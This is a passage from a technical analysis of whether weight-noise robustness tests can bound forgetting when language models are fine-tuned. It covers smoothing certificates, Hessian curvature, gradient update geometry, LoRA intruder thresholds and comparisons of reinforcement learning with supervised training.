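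Chen and colleagues divide the total fall in a score into the fall from the original score to p, which the noise test measures directly, and the further fall in the smoothed score after fine-tuning, which the theorem limits. They argue that the second fall vanishes as p approaches 1, so training a model to withstand noise should reduce both.

For any fixed distance, that is mathematically true. At a distance of σ, the theorem allows a fall of 0.29 when p = 0.9 but only 0.003 when p = 0.9999. At longer distances, p has to be absurdly close to 1 before the limit becomes useful:

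| Failure rate under noise (1 − p) | Distance at which the guarantee is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0070 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.064 |

The last radius is still shorter than 0.071, the length of the shortest update that Chen and colleagues list. Reaching the longer Alpaca update would require a failure rate below 1 in 10²³⁷⁰⁰⁰. A p of exactly 1 is also unrealistic. As Cohen and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so p can equal 1 only if the score is perfect almost everywhere. For a language model, the score would have to be perfect even at weights that produce gibberish.

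On many benchmarks p can't get close to 1, because the model makes mistakes even without noise. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.76 on MMLU and 0.84 on maths. A developer could test only the questions the model already answers correctly, which would remove this obstacle but leave the problem of distance.

### Whether larger models could fit inside the certificate

Chen and colleagues reply that the certificate is only a lower bound. It has to cover the worst direction, which normal fine-tuning doesn't follow, so fine-tuning can safely move the weights much further. This is a fair defence of the theorem, since an update outside the certified region may do no harm, and the watermarks in noisy networks often lasted well beyond their certified radius. But it assumes that fine-tuning avoids the harmful directions, which the theorem doesn't address.

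They also expect that fine-tuning will eventually stay within the certified safe distance for larger models. That distance is proportional to σ, and they estimate that the distance needed to learn a new task is proportional to √(k/d), where k measures the task's complexity. In their experiments, the basin of the model with 32 billion weights is nearly twice as wide as that of the model with seven billion. If σ keeps growing with model size while √(k/d) shrinks, a large enough model could learn the task without leaving the safe region. They call this the Randomized Smoothing Regime and acknowledge that current models aren't fully in it.

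To certify an update of 3.14 from 100,000 flawless samples, σ would have to be about 0.8. If larger models have weights about the size of GPT-2's initial ones (0.02), this noise would be about 40 times as large as the weights. Wider basins alone therefore wouldn't be enough to certify an update this long, and updates would also have to become much shorter.

The estimate √(k/d) doesn't establish that they will, because it concerns only whether a good solution exists within a given distance, and training may settle on one further away. At a fixed learning rate, the length of a full AdamW step grows in proportion to √d, so users would have to lower the rate as models grow just to keep steps the same length. Chen and colleagues cite the theory of lazy training in support, but in that theory updates are short compared with the initial weights. The certificate requires updates that are short compared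 with σ, which is a much stricter condition because the length of the initial weights also grows with √d.

Another difficulty is that the theorem limits gains as well as losses. Raising the smoothed score on a new task from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a weight update at least 2.56σ long. The theorem allows an update of that length to lower the smoothed score on an old task from 0.9 to 0.1. Widening the basin to allow a larger σ doesn't help, because both distances grow in proportion to σ.

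The guarantee allows larger weight changes if the old score is nearly perfect under noise. With p = 0.9999, the guarantee at 2.56σ is still 0.88. A large enough model could therefore learn the new task inside the certified region if it almost never failed on old tasks under noise and fine-tuning took nearly the shortest route the theorem allows. If the model were used without noise, its score on the new task could rise over a shorter distance, but the guarantee for the old tasks wouldn't apply to it.

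## Curvature: when noise does and does not exceed fine-tuning

The smoothing certificate is too weak for real updates because it has to cover the worst direction in weight space. A fine-tuning run moves the model in only one direction, and if the move is small, the damage depends on the slope and curvature of the old loss in that direction. Comparing these with the curvature averaged over all directions gives a precise condition for when noise does more damage than fine-tuning.

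### The gradient and the Hessian

Let L be the old loss, θ the model's d weights and v a small change to them. The gradient g lists the slope of L along each weight. The Hessian H is a d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures along the individual weights, and each of the other entries describes how a change in one weight alters the slope along another. The second-order expansion of the loss is

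L(θ + v) − L(θ) ≈ g·v + ½vᵀHv.

g·v is the sum, over all weights, of each slope times the change in that weight. vᵀHv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself.

The off-diagonal entries matter because weights interact. If the loss is (x + y)², its curvature is 2 along x and 2 along y. The curvature is 4 in the direction where x and y rise equally, because their effects add, and 0 in the direction where one rises and the other falls by the same amount, because the loss stays the same.

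In general, the curvature along an update u is

κ(u) = uᵀHu / |u|².

Every Hessian has d perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which these interactions vanish. The curvatures along them are its eigenvalues, 4 and 0 in this example. For any other direction u, κ(u) is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of u's squared length that lies along its eigenvector.

### When noise of equal length does more damage

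Under isotropic noise, each component of v is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over many draws, the expansion becomes much simpler:

1. The gradient term averages to zero, because each vᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative.
2. For two different weights, the product vᵢvⱼ also averages to zero, so the off-diagonal entries drop out.
3. Each vᵢ² averages to σ², which leaves only the diagonal entries.

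The average damage from noise is therefore

N(σ) ≈ (σ²/2) tr(H),

where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the sum of the eigenvalues. Since noise has length σ√d, this equals half the squared length times the mean curvature, h̄ = tr(H)/d. For a fine-tuning update,

R(u) ≈ g·u + ½|u|²κ(u).

If the gradient term is negligible and the noise has the same length as the update, the lengths cancel. The equal-distance bound then holds exactly when the curvature along the update is no greater than the mean curvature, κ(u) ≤ h̄. In the earlier two-weight model, with old loss 9x² + y², the curvature is 18 along x and 2 along y, and the mean is 10, so the bound fails for an update along x but holds for one along y.

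The same formulas can explain the result for the small GPT-2 model, where, if the published units are right, fine-tuning on code did about 50,000 times as much damage as noise of equal length. The model's noise damage at σ = 0.010 implies a trace of about 1,600 and a mean curvature of about 0.0000126. Curvature alone would explain the forgetting if the fine-tuning update had an effective curvature of very roughly 0.65.

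A curvature of 0.65 is only 0.04% of the trace. If the model had a single direction that steep, flattening it completely would reduce the damage from noise by 0.04%, too little for any noise test to detect.

### A few steep directions among millions of flat ones

Curvature in trained networks is very uneven across directions. If it were similar in every direction, the criterion would be easy to meet. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual picture as a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. They report that the eigenvalues of well-trained image and language models follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) for some exponent α.

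Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues in unusual detail for a language model with 168 million weights. The Hessian has about 28 quadrillion entries, too many to store, so they multiplied a random vector by it 1,200 times in succession and inferred the distribution from the results. One run used about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 GPUs and could resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

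In the tail of the spectrum, they found an exponent of about 0.65 for the Hessian. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, it was about 0.96. If these power laws held over the whole spectrum, the largest curvature would compare with the mean as follows:

| Exponent α | Largest curvature, relative to the mean | Share of eigenvectors with above-average curvature |
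|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 78,000 times | 20% |
| 0.96 | 5.8 million times | 7% |

This picture is rough, because the largest eigenvalues don't follow the same law as the tail, and Meterez and colleagues build each layer's learning-rate multiplier into their Hessian. But it explains how most directions can satisfy the criterion while some break it by a very large factor. With α = 0.65, an update needs only about 0.001% of its squared length along the steepest direction for its curvature to exceed the mean, so even one at 89.8 degrees to that direction can break the equal-distance bound.

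Negative eigenvalues, which occur in directions where the loss curves downwards, make the mean an even poorer guide because they cancel positive ones in the trace. If the eigenvalues were 18 and −14, the mean would be only 2, although one direction would be as steep as before. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in their model. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large ones in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, though from a much coarser calculation with only ten multiplications.

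The negative eigenvalues may depend on which text defines the old loss. In *HessFormer* (2025), an analysis of the Pythia models, they disappeared when the calculation used more of the models' training data, but large ones persisted on a different dataset. A developer who lacks the original training data and runs the noise test on substitute text could get a reassuringly low number partly because negative curvature cancels positive curvature.

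### When the noise is much longer than the update

Noise can still do more damage than fine-tuning along a steep direction if the noise is long enough. Noise of length 251 does more damage than an update of length |u| when

κ(u) < (251/|u|)² h̄,

again without the gradient term. For the updates that Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B and related models, the limits are:

| Update | Distance | Noise does more damage if the curvature along the update is below |
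|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, shorter update | 0.25 | 1,000,000 times the mean |
| Alpaca, longer update | 3.14 | 6,400 times the mean |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 2.7 times the mean |
| Distilled model | 359 | 0.49 times the mean |

The Alpaca updates are much smaller than the noise, which is the best geometric argument for the fixed-noise bound but doesn't guarantee it. If a model with seven billion weights followed the power law with α = 0.65, its largest curvature would be about 880,000 times the mean. The longer Alpaca update would then do more damage than the noise if 0.7% of its squared length lay along the direction of largest curvature. With α = 0.96, about 0.003% would be enough.

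The margin is small for the 1M model, and the requirement for the distilled model is stricter than the equal-distance bound. The actual curvature along these two updates is unknown.

### The slope of the old loss

The criterion leaves out the gradient term, which averages to zero under noise but not in training. For very short updates, the gradient term can matter more than the curvature. Suppose the old loss rises by 0.001 per unit of distance along an update, in a model with the mean curvature estimated for the small GPT-2. If the curvature along the update is not negative, an update of length 0.1 raises the loss by at least 0.0001, about 1,600 times as much as noise of the same length. At length 0.01, the factor is about 16,000. Halving the length halves the gradient term but quarters the damage from noise, so no fixed multiple of the noise damage bounds the damage from every short update.

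This means the equal-distance bound does not hold in general, but the rise in loss is too small to worry a user. It also barely weakens the fixed-noise bound, because the slope term shrinks to zero with the update while the damage from the fixed noise stays the same.

If the slope is negative, fine-tuning lowers the loss on old data at first. The curvature eventually cancels this gain, and the loss returns to its starting value at a distance of 2|s|/κ(u), where s is the slope per unit of distance. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured the equivalent point in OLMo-2 7B in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They computed a training step on new data, then searched for the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss on old data. The search typically takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

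The new data was a mixture of maths and DCLM, the web text from the model's pretraining. When the mixture was mostly maths, the DCLM loss could rise after a step about a tenth as long as the one that raised the loss on other tasks. Adding DCLM allowed longer steps without raising any of the tracked losses, and the longest was at about 70% DCLM. In later training runs of a billion tokens each on different mixtures, about 60% DCLM gave the best compromise between maths and general knowledge.

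The tenfold difference doesn't necessarily mean that the DCLM loss curves ten times as sharply, because the safe distance also depends on the slope. After four trillion tokens of training on DCLM, the model may have had little left to gain on it, so even modest curvature would soon have outweighed the improvement. Either way, the safe distance depended on the new data, which a noise test doesn't use.

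### How well the expansion predicts real forgetting

All of this assumes that the weight changes are small enough for the second-order expansion to hold. Meterez and colleagues tested the expansion during pretraining by replacing the loss with a quadratic approximation (using the Gauss–Newton matrix), training on that, and evaluating the resulting weights on the true loss. Starting 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for a stretch of 8% to 10% of the training budget, close to the longest they tried. Starting from the halfway point, it stayed that accurate for at most 2% of the budget. The expansion therefore works best near the end of pretraining, which is where fine-tuning usually starts, but these runs continued on the same kind of data.

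*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* includes a more direct test. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on code and compared the actual rise in the old loss with ½|u|²κ(u), computed from the real update in each run. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting. It was fairly accurate for low fine-tuning learning rates and for models with short pretraining, but overestimated more as the learning rate or the length of pretraining increased. It was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models.

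The curvature estimate leaves out the gradient term on the grounds that long pretraining makes the gradient small. A downhill slope could therefore explain some of the overestimate. The loss may also have risen more slowly than a quadratic as the updates got longer. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but real forgetting tended to be milder than the curvature implied.

Strong noise has the opposite effect. At σ = 0.035, the damage to the small GPT-2 model was more than four times what the quadratic rule predicts from the result at σ = 0.010. The two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues solved shows where such an excess can come from. Its average damage from noise is

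2kσ²(a₁ + … + aₙ) + k³σ⁴,

where k is the width of the network and the a's are the strengths of the features it has learned. The first term comes from the curvature. The second arises because noise in one layer multiplies noise in the other, and the second-order expansion misses it. In the earlier example, with k = 100, σ = 0.1 and features of 10, 5 and 1, the curvature term is 32 and the other is 100. Curvature explains less than a quarter of the damage. At σ = 0.01, it explains 97%.

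At long distances, the formula underestimates the damage from noise and overestimates the damage from fine-tuning. Both errors favour the noise bound, so noise could do more damage than a long update even if the curvature along the update is several times the mean. Errors of this size are far too small to reverse a factor of 50,000.

Low curvature at the starting point also does not protect against what happens further away, as Watts and colleagues point out. Su and Zhang found the same problem with a simpler, first-order model of individual facts. One version of their bound assumes that a fact's response to weight changes, measured locally, stays constant during fine-tuning. This version failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. For all 34 facts on which it failed, the response changed by at least as much as the fact's distance from being forgotten. A stricter version that allows for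 these changes held in all 112 conditions but certified fewer facts.

### A bound from the update is not a bound from noise

Watts and colleagues call their formula an "empirical upper bound" on forgetting, the same phrase that Chen and colleagues use for noise, but the two claims are very different. The formula needs κ(u), which can only be calculated once the model has been fine-tuned, and by then it is easier to measure the forgetting directly. The formula is valuable because it helps explain why models trained with SAM or higher peak learning rates forgot less. Both reduced the curvature along the update.

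The response to weak noise depends only on the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, and many different sets of curvatures have the same trace. For example, two directions with curvatures of 10 and 10 respond to weak noise the same way as two with curvatures of 18 and 2, but the worst update of a given size does 1.8 times as much damage in the second case.

One bound does follow from noise alone. If no eigenvalue is negative, the largest can't exceed their sum, so κ(u) ≤ tr(H). With a negligible gradient, the quadratic formula then gives

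R(u) ≤ (|u|/σ)² N(σ).

An update of length σ therefore does no more damage than noise of strength σ, which is √d times as long. The same factor of √d makes the smoothing certificate so small. For the longer Alpaca update and σ = 0.003, the formula allows up to about 1.1 million times the damage from noise. A developer can tighten this bound only by learning something about the update's direction, which the noise test doesn't measure.

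### The same model in different units

Even for a fixed model and a fixed dataset, the comparison between noise and fine-tuning depends on how the network happens to store its function. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its output for an input of 1 is ab, and suppose the old loss is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) all give the same output for every input. Their average damage under noise is

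σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴.

With σ = 0.01, this is 0.0002 for (1, 1) but 0.01 for either of the others, 50 times as much.

Now suppose a user freezes b and trains a until the network outputs 1.2. The old loss rises by 0.04 in all three networks, because they still compute the same function as each other.

| Starting weights (a, b) | Change in a | Distance | Damage from fine-tuning | Damage from noise of equal length |
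|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1 | 10 to 12 | 2 | 0.04 | 204 |
| 1, 1 | 1 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0404 |
| 0.1, 10 | 0.1 to 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The equal-distance bound holds by a factor of about 5,000 in the first row, barely holds in the second and fails in the third, even though the model's behaviour, the new task and the forgetting are the same in all three.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of rescaling to argue against the idea that models in flat minima make better predictions on new data. It proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive signals and block negative ones), rescaling the two layers can make the largest curvature at a typical minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function. Language models allow similar changes. In each attention layer of a GPT-2-style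 model, for example, the signal goes through the value matrix and then the output matrix with no nonlinear step in between, so multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the output the same.

Trained models are arguably rarely so lopsided. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a network made its measured sharpness jump, but that further training quickly brought it down. The paper concludes that rescaling puts the network in an "unnatural" region. Even so, milder imbalances could distort a comparison between models trained in different ways. A developer could also rebalance a finished model's layers to improve its noise score without making it less prone to forgetting, at least when users fine-tune to a given level of performance. If they instead use a fixed learning rate and number of steps, rescaling can change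 how much the model learns and forgets.

### Three ways to scale the noise

If each weight i receives noise of its own strength σᵢ, the average damage for small noise is

½(σ₁²H₁₁ + … + σ_d²H_dd).

The choice of scaling therefore decides how much each weight's curvature counts. Applied to the example above, the three groups' scalings compare as follows:

| Noise in each layer | Used by | Noise damage at (10, 0.1), relative to (1, 1) |
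|---|---|---|
| Same σ for every weight | Chen and colleagues | 50 times |
| In proportion to the spread of the initial weights | Springer and colleagues | 50 times, if a and b had the same initial spread |
| In proportion to the length of the layer's current weights | Watts and colleagues | the same |

A single σ is the natural choice for comparing ordinary distances, and it matches the smoothing theorem. Scaling by the initial spread accounts for some layers starting with larger weights than others, but not for how the weights grow or shrink during training.

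Scaling the noise by the current weights removes the problem in the example. If the noise is a fraction γ of each weight, the damage is 2γ²(ab)² + γ⁴(ab)², which depends only on the product ab. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same idea by multiplying a layer's flatness measure by the squared length of its weights. This correction handles rescaling of whole layers, but many networks also allow individual units within a layer to be rescaled. That changes the size of the noise relative to each unit's weights, so the result can still shift.

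The choice also affects what a given noise strength means. For weights of GPT-2's typical initial size, the strongest noise that Watts and colleagues used corresponds to a σ of about 0.0005, a twentieth of the σ = 0.010 used above to estimate the small GPT-2's curvature. If the noise is relative to each layer, a fair equal-distance test has to measure the update the same way, by dividing the change in each layer by the length of that layer's weights. An update that is short in ordinary units may be long by this measure if it falls mainly on layers with small weights.

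## Why fine-tuning updates do not behave like random ones

Random noise has only a small component along the few directions in which the loss on old text curves steeply. A fine-tuning update can have a larger one, because training computes the update from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes text, and old and new text produce many of the same activations.

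### How gradients give an update its direction

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A layer with matrix W receives the activations for one token as a list of numbers, x, and outputs Wx. Let δ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient with respect to W is then δxᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηδxᵀ from W, which changes the layer's output for any other input z by

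−η(x·z)δ.

The dot product x·z measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they are perpendicular, the layer's output for z doesn't change. If z equals x, the output for z changes in the same way as the output for x, even if z comes from an old task where that change does harm.

A batch adds up many of these products, so the step affects only inputs that overlap with some of the inputs in that batch. Customer-service conversations share grammar, punctuation and common words with the original training text, so many old inputs should overlap with the new ones. Random noise, by contrast, changes the outputs for all inputs of the same length equally, on average.

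In practice, AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates aren't exact sums of these products, and the activations change as earlier layers train. Both effects spread the update over somewhat more directions.

### A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs

Suppose two changes to a 4096 × 4096 matrix have the same total size F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first is random noise, so each entry has a standard deviation of F/4096. For an input of length 1, each of the 4,096 outputs typically changes by F/4096, so the whole output moves by √4096 × F/4096 = F/64.

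The second change is a rank-one matrix, Fabᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors. A gradient step on a single token has this form. It moves the output for the input b by a distance F, 64 times as far as the noise does.

Noise also has a worst input, for which it moves the output by about F/32, so the rank-one change's largest effect is only 32 times the noise's. But the old data doesn't depend on the noise draw, so old inputs will rarely align with the noise's worst input, and a ratio of 64 is usually the fairer comparison.

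For other inputs, the effect of the rank-one change depends on the cosine of the angle between the input and b:

| Cosine between the old input and b | Rank-one effect, relative to noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.016 | equal |
| 0 | none |

A random input typically has a cosine of 1/64, or 0.016, with the rank-one change's input direction, so the two changes move the outputs for random inputs equally far on average. The rank-one change moves outputs further only if the old inputs share its input direction. If they do, and the loss rises with the square of the change in output, a 64 times larger change in output does 4,096 times the damage. Even a large change along *a* is harmless, though, if it has no effect on later layers.

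Updates from whole training runs lie between these extremes. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured the stable rank of such updates, which is F² divided by the square of the largest effect on an input of length 1. Stable rank is 1 for the rank-one change and about 1,024 for the noise. In a four-billion-weight model that they trained with reinforcement learning, the average was between 60 and 103. In a 4096 × 4096 layer, the largest effect of an update with that stable rank is six to eight times the typical effect of noise with the same F.

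### When new examples have to disturb old outputs

Awasthi and colleagues extend this reasoning to all the weights at once. They call unintended changes elsewhere "fine-tuning spillover". In their theorem, described earlier, the smallest possible change to the old outputs is proportional to γ, a measure of overlap.

In the lazy regime, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely within the space spanned by the directions that change the outputs on the new examples fastest. The quantity γ is the smallest change in the old outputs that a unit step in that space can cause. Each new example adds directions to the space, so γ can only stay the same or fall, which is why the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows.

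They tested the idea on linear regression, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer, all with 80-dimensional inputs. They pretrained each model on two groups of inputs, A and B, then changed the labels on a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. The inputs in each group lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the more dimensions the two subspaces shared, the more the outputs on B changed. Penalising movement away from the original weights made the updates much shorter, but the outputs on B still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

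Suppose, as an idealisation of the linear model, that the inputs lie exactly in their subspaces and spread evenly within them. The update then lies in A's six dimensions, while noise spreads over all 80. If B shares all six dimensions, the whole update affects B, but only 6/80 of the noise's squared length does. The squared change in B's outputs is therefore about 13 times as large for the update as for noise of the same length. If B shares none of the dimensions, the update doesn't affect B at all.

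In another experiment, they made B's inputs up to 80 times more variable. This put B further from the fine-tuning examples, yet spillover grew. They take this as evidence against the idea that spillover mainly affects nearby inputs. That's fair, but part of the growth is due to the size of the inputs, because in a linear model the same weight change alters outputs more when inputs are larger. They did not test language models.

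### How strong a LoRA update can be

LoRA, the method Su and Zhang used, concentrates its changes by design. It adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a layer's original matrix. The product has rank at most r, often about 16, so it acts on at most r independent input directions.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong such an update can be before it disrupts a layer. A matrix scales each of a set of perpendicular input directions by an amount called a singular value. Earlier work found that LoRA can create "intruder dimensions", new directions that have some of the layer's largest singular values but little resemblance to any of the original directions. Shrinking these dimensions restored some of the model's earlier behaviour.

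For a square layer with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the critical strength is

1 / (average of z/(z² − sᵢ²) over all i),

where z is slightly larger than s₁. An intruder should appear when the largest singular value of the update exceeds this strength. If s₁ is much larger than nearly all the others, the threshold is close to s₁. If many singular values are near the top, the average is larger and the threshold is lower. In a layer of pure noise, it is half of s₁.

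They tested the formula on 18 adapters (trained LoRA updates) for seven models, scaling each adapter up and down to find the threshold at which intruders appeared in each layer. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers would have scored 83%, but that median is known only after running the scans. The formula was more useful for separating layers with intruders from layers without them. Given a random layer of each kind, it ranked the one with an intruder as riskier about 89% of the time.

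The derivation assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the layer's original directions. Real adapters produced intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. About half of the discrepancy came from the trained updates' alignment with the original directions, and most of the rest came from having several chances to cross the threshold instead of one.

Forgetting set in at adapter strengths fairly close to the thresholds at which intruders had appeared. Doubling the strength of a maths adapter for Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.2 to 13.7, and a second doubling raised it to 15,562. Across 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value at 0.8 to 2.3 times the median threshold.

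To separate the effect of crossing the threshold from the effect of size, they scaled up only the layers above the threshold, or only those below it, by the same total amount. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they scaled those below. They report this as a 240-fold difference, but in NLL the rises are 7.6 and 2.1. The comparison is also uneven, because 221 of the model's 224 matrices were above the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below, perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69 respectively. Crossing the threshold makes an update more harmful, but updates below it can still do considerable damage.

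*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) also links growth in an adapter's singular values to the loss of pretrained abilities.

A developer can calculate the critical strength from the released weights alone, as with the noise test. A user could then compare an adapter's strength with it and weaken the adapter if necessary. In Mistral-7B, halving the learning rate cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 without reducing maths accuracy.

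The threshold explains little about full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly. In two models, Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread each update over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and that the strongest direction typically had less than 1% of the critical strength. Full fine-tuning can still lead to serious forgetting, so intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting.

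### One model trained in several ways

Two papers happen to use the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which makes it possible to compare training methods by both distance and damage. Hoy and colleagues trained it on four tasks in turn, using two methods:

- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers from the model and makes the better ones more likely.
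- Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights many times, score each noisy model, and move the weights towards the noise draws that scored well.

*MixSD* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model invented facts or new arithmetic operations. It also tests an alternative that replaces the supplied answers with the model's own wording. MMLU accuracy was about 77.5% before training in both papers.

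| Training | Distance | Change in MMLU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, four tasks | 173 | −3.7 |
| GRPO, four tasks | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Supervised, invented facts | 5.3 | −9.5 |
| Supervised, arithmetic | 4.1 | −49.6 |
| Arithmetic in the model's own wording | 4.6 | −6.0 |

The last two updates have nearly the same length, but one does about eight times as much damage as the other. The model trained on its own wording also learned the arithmetic better, scoring 89% against the other model's 73%.

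The evolution-strategies row approximates the effect of random noise, because Hoy and colleagues found that moving along this update lowered scores on other tasks about as much as moving the same distance in a random direction. The update has length 173, which in this model corresponds to noise with σ ≈ 0.0027. Supervised training on harmless arithmetic moved the weights only 4.1 units but lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 times as many points.

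This is strong evidence against both the equal-distance bound and a fixed-noise bound with σ₀ ≈ 0.003. A user could end up with this model, unlike the models made by stretching the Alpaca direction in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The comparison combines results from two papers whose test procedures may differ, but the starting scores are nearly identical, so different procedures are unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points.

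Some of the drop in score may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. *MixSD* trained a smaller model on a larger set of invented facts, and almost all of that model's MMLU errors afterward either mentioned those facts or were short template answers with no reasoning.

### Evolution strategies resemble noise

An evolution-strategies update resembles noise because it is mostly an average of noise. Hoy and colleagues show that the weights move like a random walk if the score barely depends on most directions. After T steps, the expected squared distance is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the number of noise draws per step. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about four billion weights), the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

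Dividing that distance by √d gives a matching noise strength of α√(T/N), which someone could calculate before training. Noise is therefore a fair stand-in for much of the incidental damage from evolution strategies. But noise doesn't reproduce the effects of what the model learns, which can extend to other abilities. For example, the model in the table got 2.2 points better at following instructions.

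Researchers disagree about whether this wandering causes forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes the forgetting to the length and density of the updates, which were about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings, and Ba, Zheng and colleagues think overfitting to small training sets explains the earlier results better. They also found that only the larger changes to individual weights improved the target task, so much of the movement had little effect. But random directions can't overfit, and in Hoy and colleagues' tests, moving the weights far enough in random directions also harmed performance on other tasks, so distance is probably part of the explanation.

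Random noise is a poor substitute for a GRPO update, because moving the weights along the update lowered scores on other tasks more than moving them the same distance in a random direction. The error is less dangerous for GRPO, though, because the actual update was so short that it did little harm.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with supervised training and with GRPO, trying dozens of settings for each. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the GRPO models had kept more of their old abilities.

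They attribute this to the fact that GRPO trains on the model's own answers. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers the model had not written behaved like supervised training. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning, so the training text seems to matter more than the algorithm.

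The gradient helps explain why. If the model gives the target token a probability p, the size of the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about ten times larger for a token with a probability near 0 than for one with a probability of 0.9. In the invented-facts datasets, 27% to 42% of the target tokens had a probability below 0.034%. Using the model's own wording reduced that share to between 4% and 8%.

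The number of weights that change is a poor explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Hoy and colleagues found that 88% of the weights barely changed under GRPO, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced similar results to 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds very small updates to zero. When they used 32-bit arithmetic, the sparsity disappeared and their models performed just as well.

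### What best predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors of forgetting in a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it got at clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of outputs could solve the task perfectly.

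| Predictor | Share of the variation in forgetting it explained |
|---|---|
| Change in outputs on the new task | 96% |
| Distance, weighted by each weight's estimated curvature | 58% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 58% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of the absolute weight changes | 34% |

The first predictor is the KL divergence from the original model, which is the average drop in the log-probability of the original model's answers. It explained 71% of the variation in their language models.

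Other groups found a weaker link between change in outputs and forgetting in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, which would account for 27% of the variation in forgetting if the relationship is linear. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one, even though its outputs had changed more. *GFT* (2026) supports the original finding, as supervised training caused both the largest change in outputs and the most forgetting. Change in outputs is a useful predictor of forgetting but doesn't determine it by itself.

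*MixSD* more directly compares how distance and curvature correlate with forgetting. For each update, it estimates the ratio of the curvature along the update to the mean curvature. When the slope is negligible, the equal-distance bound holds only if this ratio is at most 1. Across 40 to 45 checkpoints at each of three model sizes, the ratio's correlations with forgetting were 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, compared with 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for squared distance.

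Direction therefore predicted forgetting better than distance did, though distance still matters. One model with a ratio of 0.49 lost an average of 51.5 percentage points across five benchmarks after its weights moved more than four times as far as those of the supervised model trained on the same facts.

For supervised training, the ratio ranged from 0.77 to 2.14 and exceeded 1 in six of nine cases. If these estimates were accurate, supervised updates would be at most about twice as harmful as noise of the same length, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic result above. The estimates are probably too low because they ignore interactions between weights. For example, if the loss depends only on the sum of 4,096 weights and an update raises them all equally, the changes add up, and the true curvature along the update is 4,096 times the mean. An estimate that treats each weight separately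 would still give a ratio of 1.

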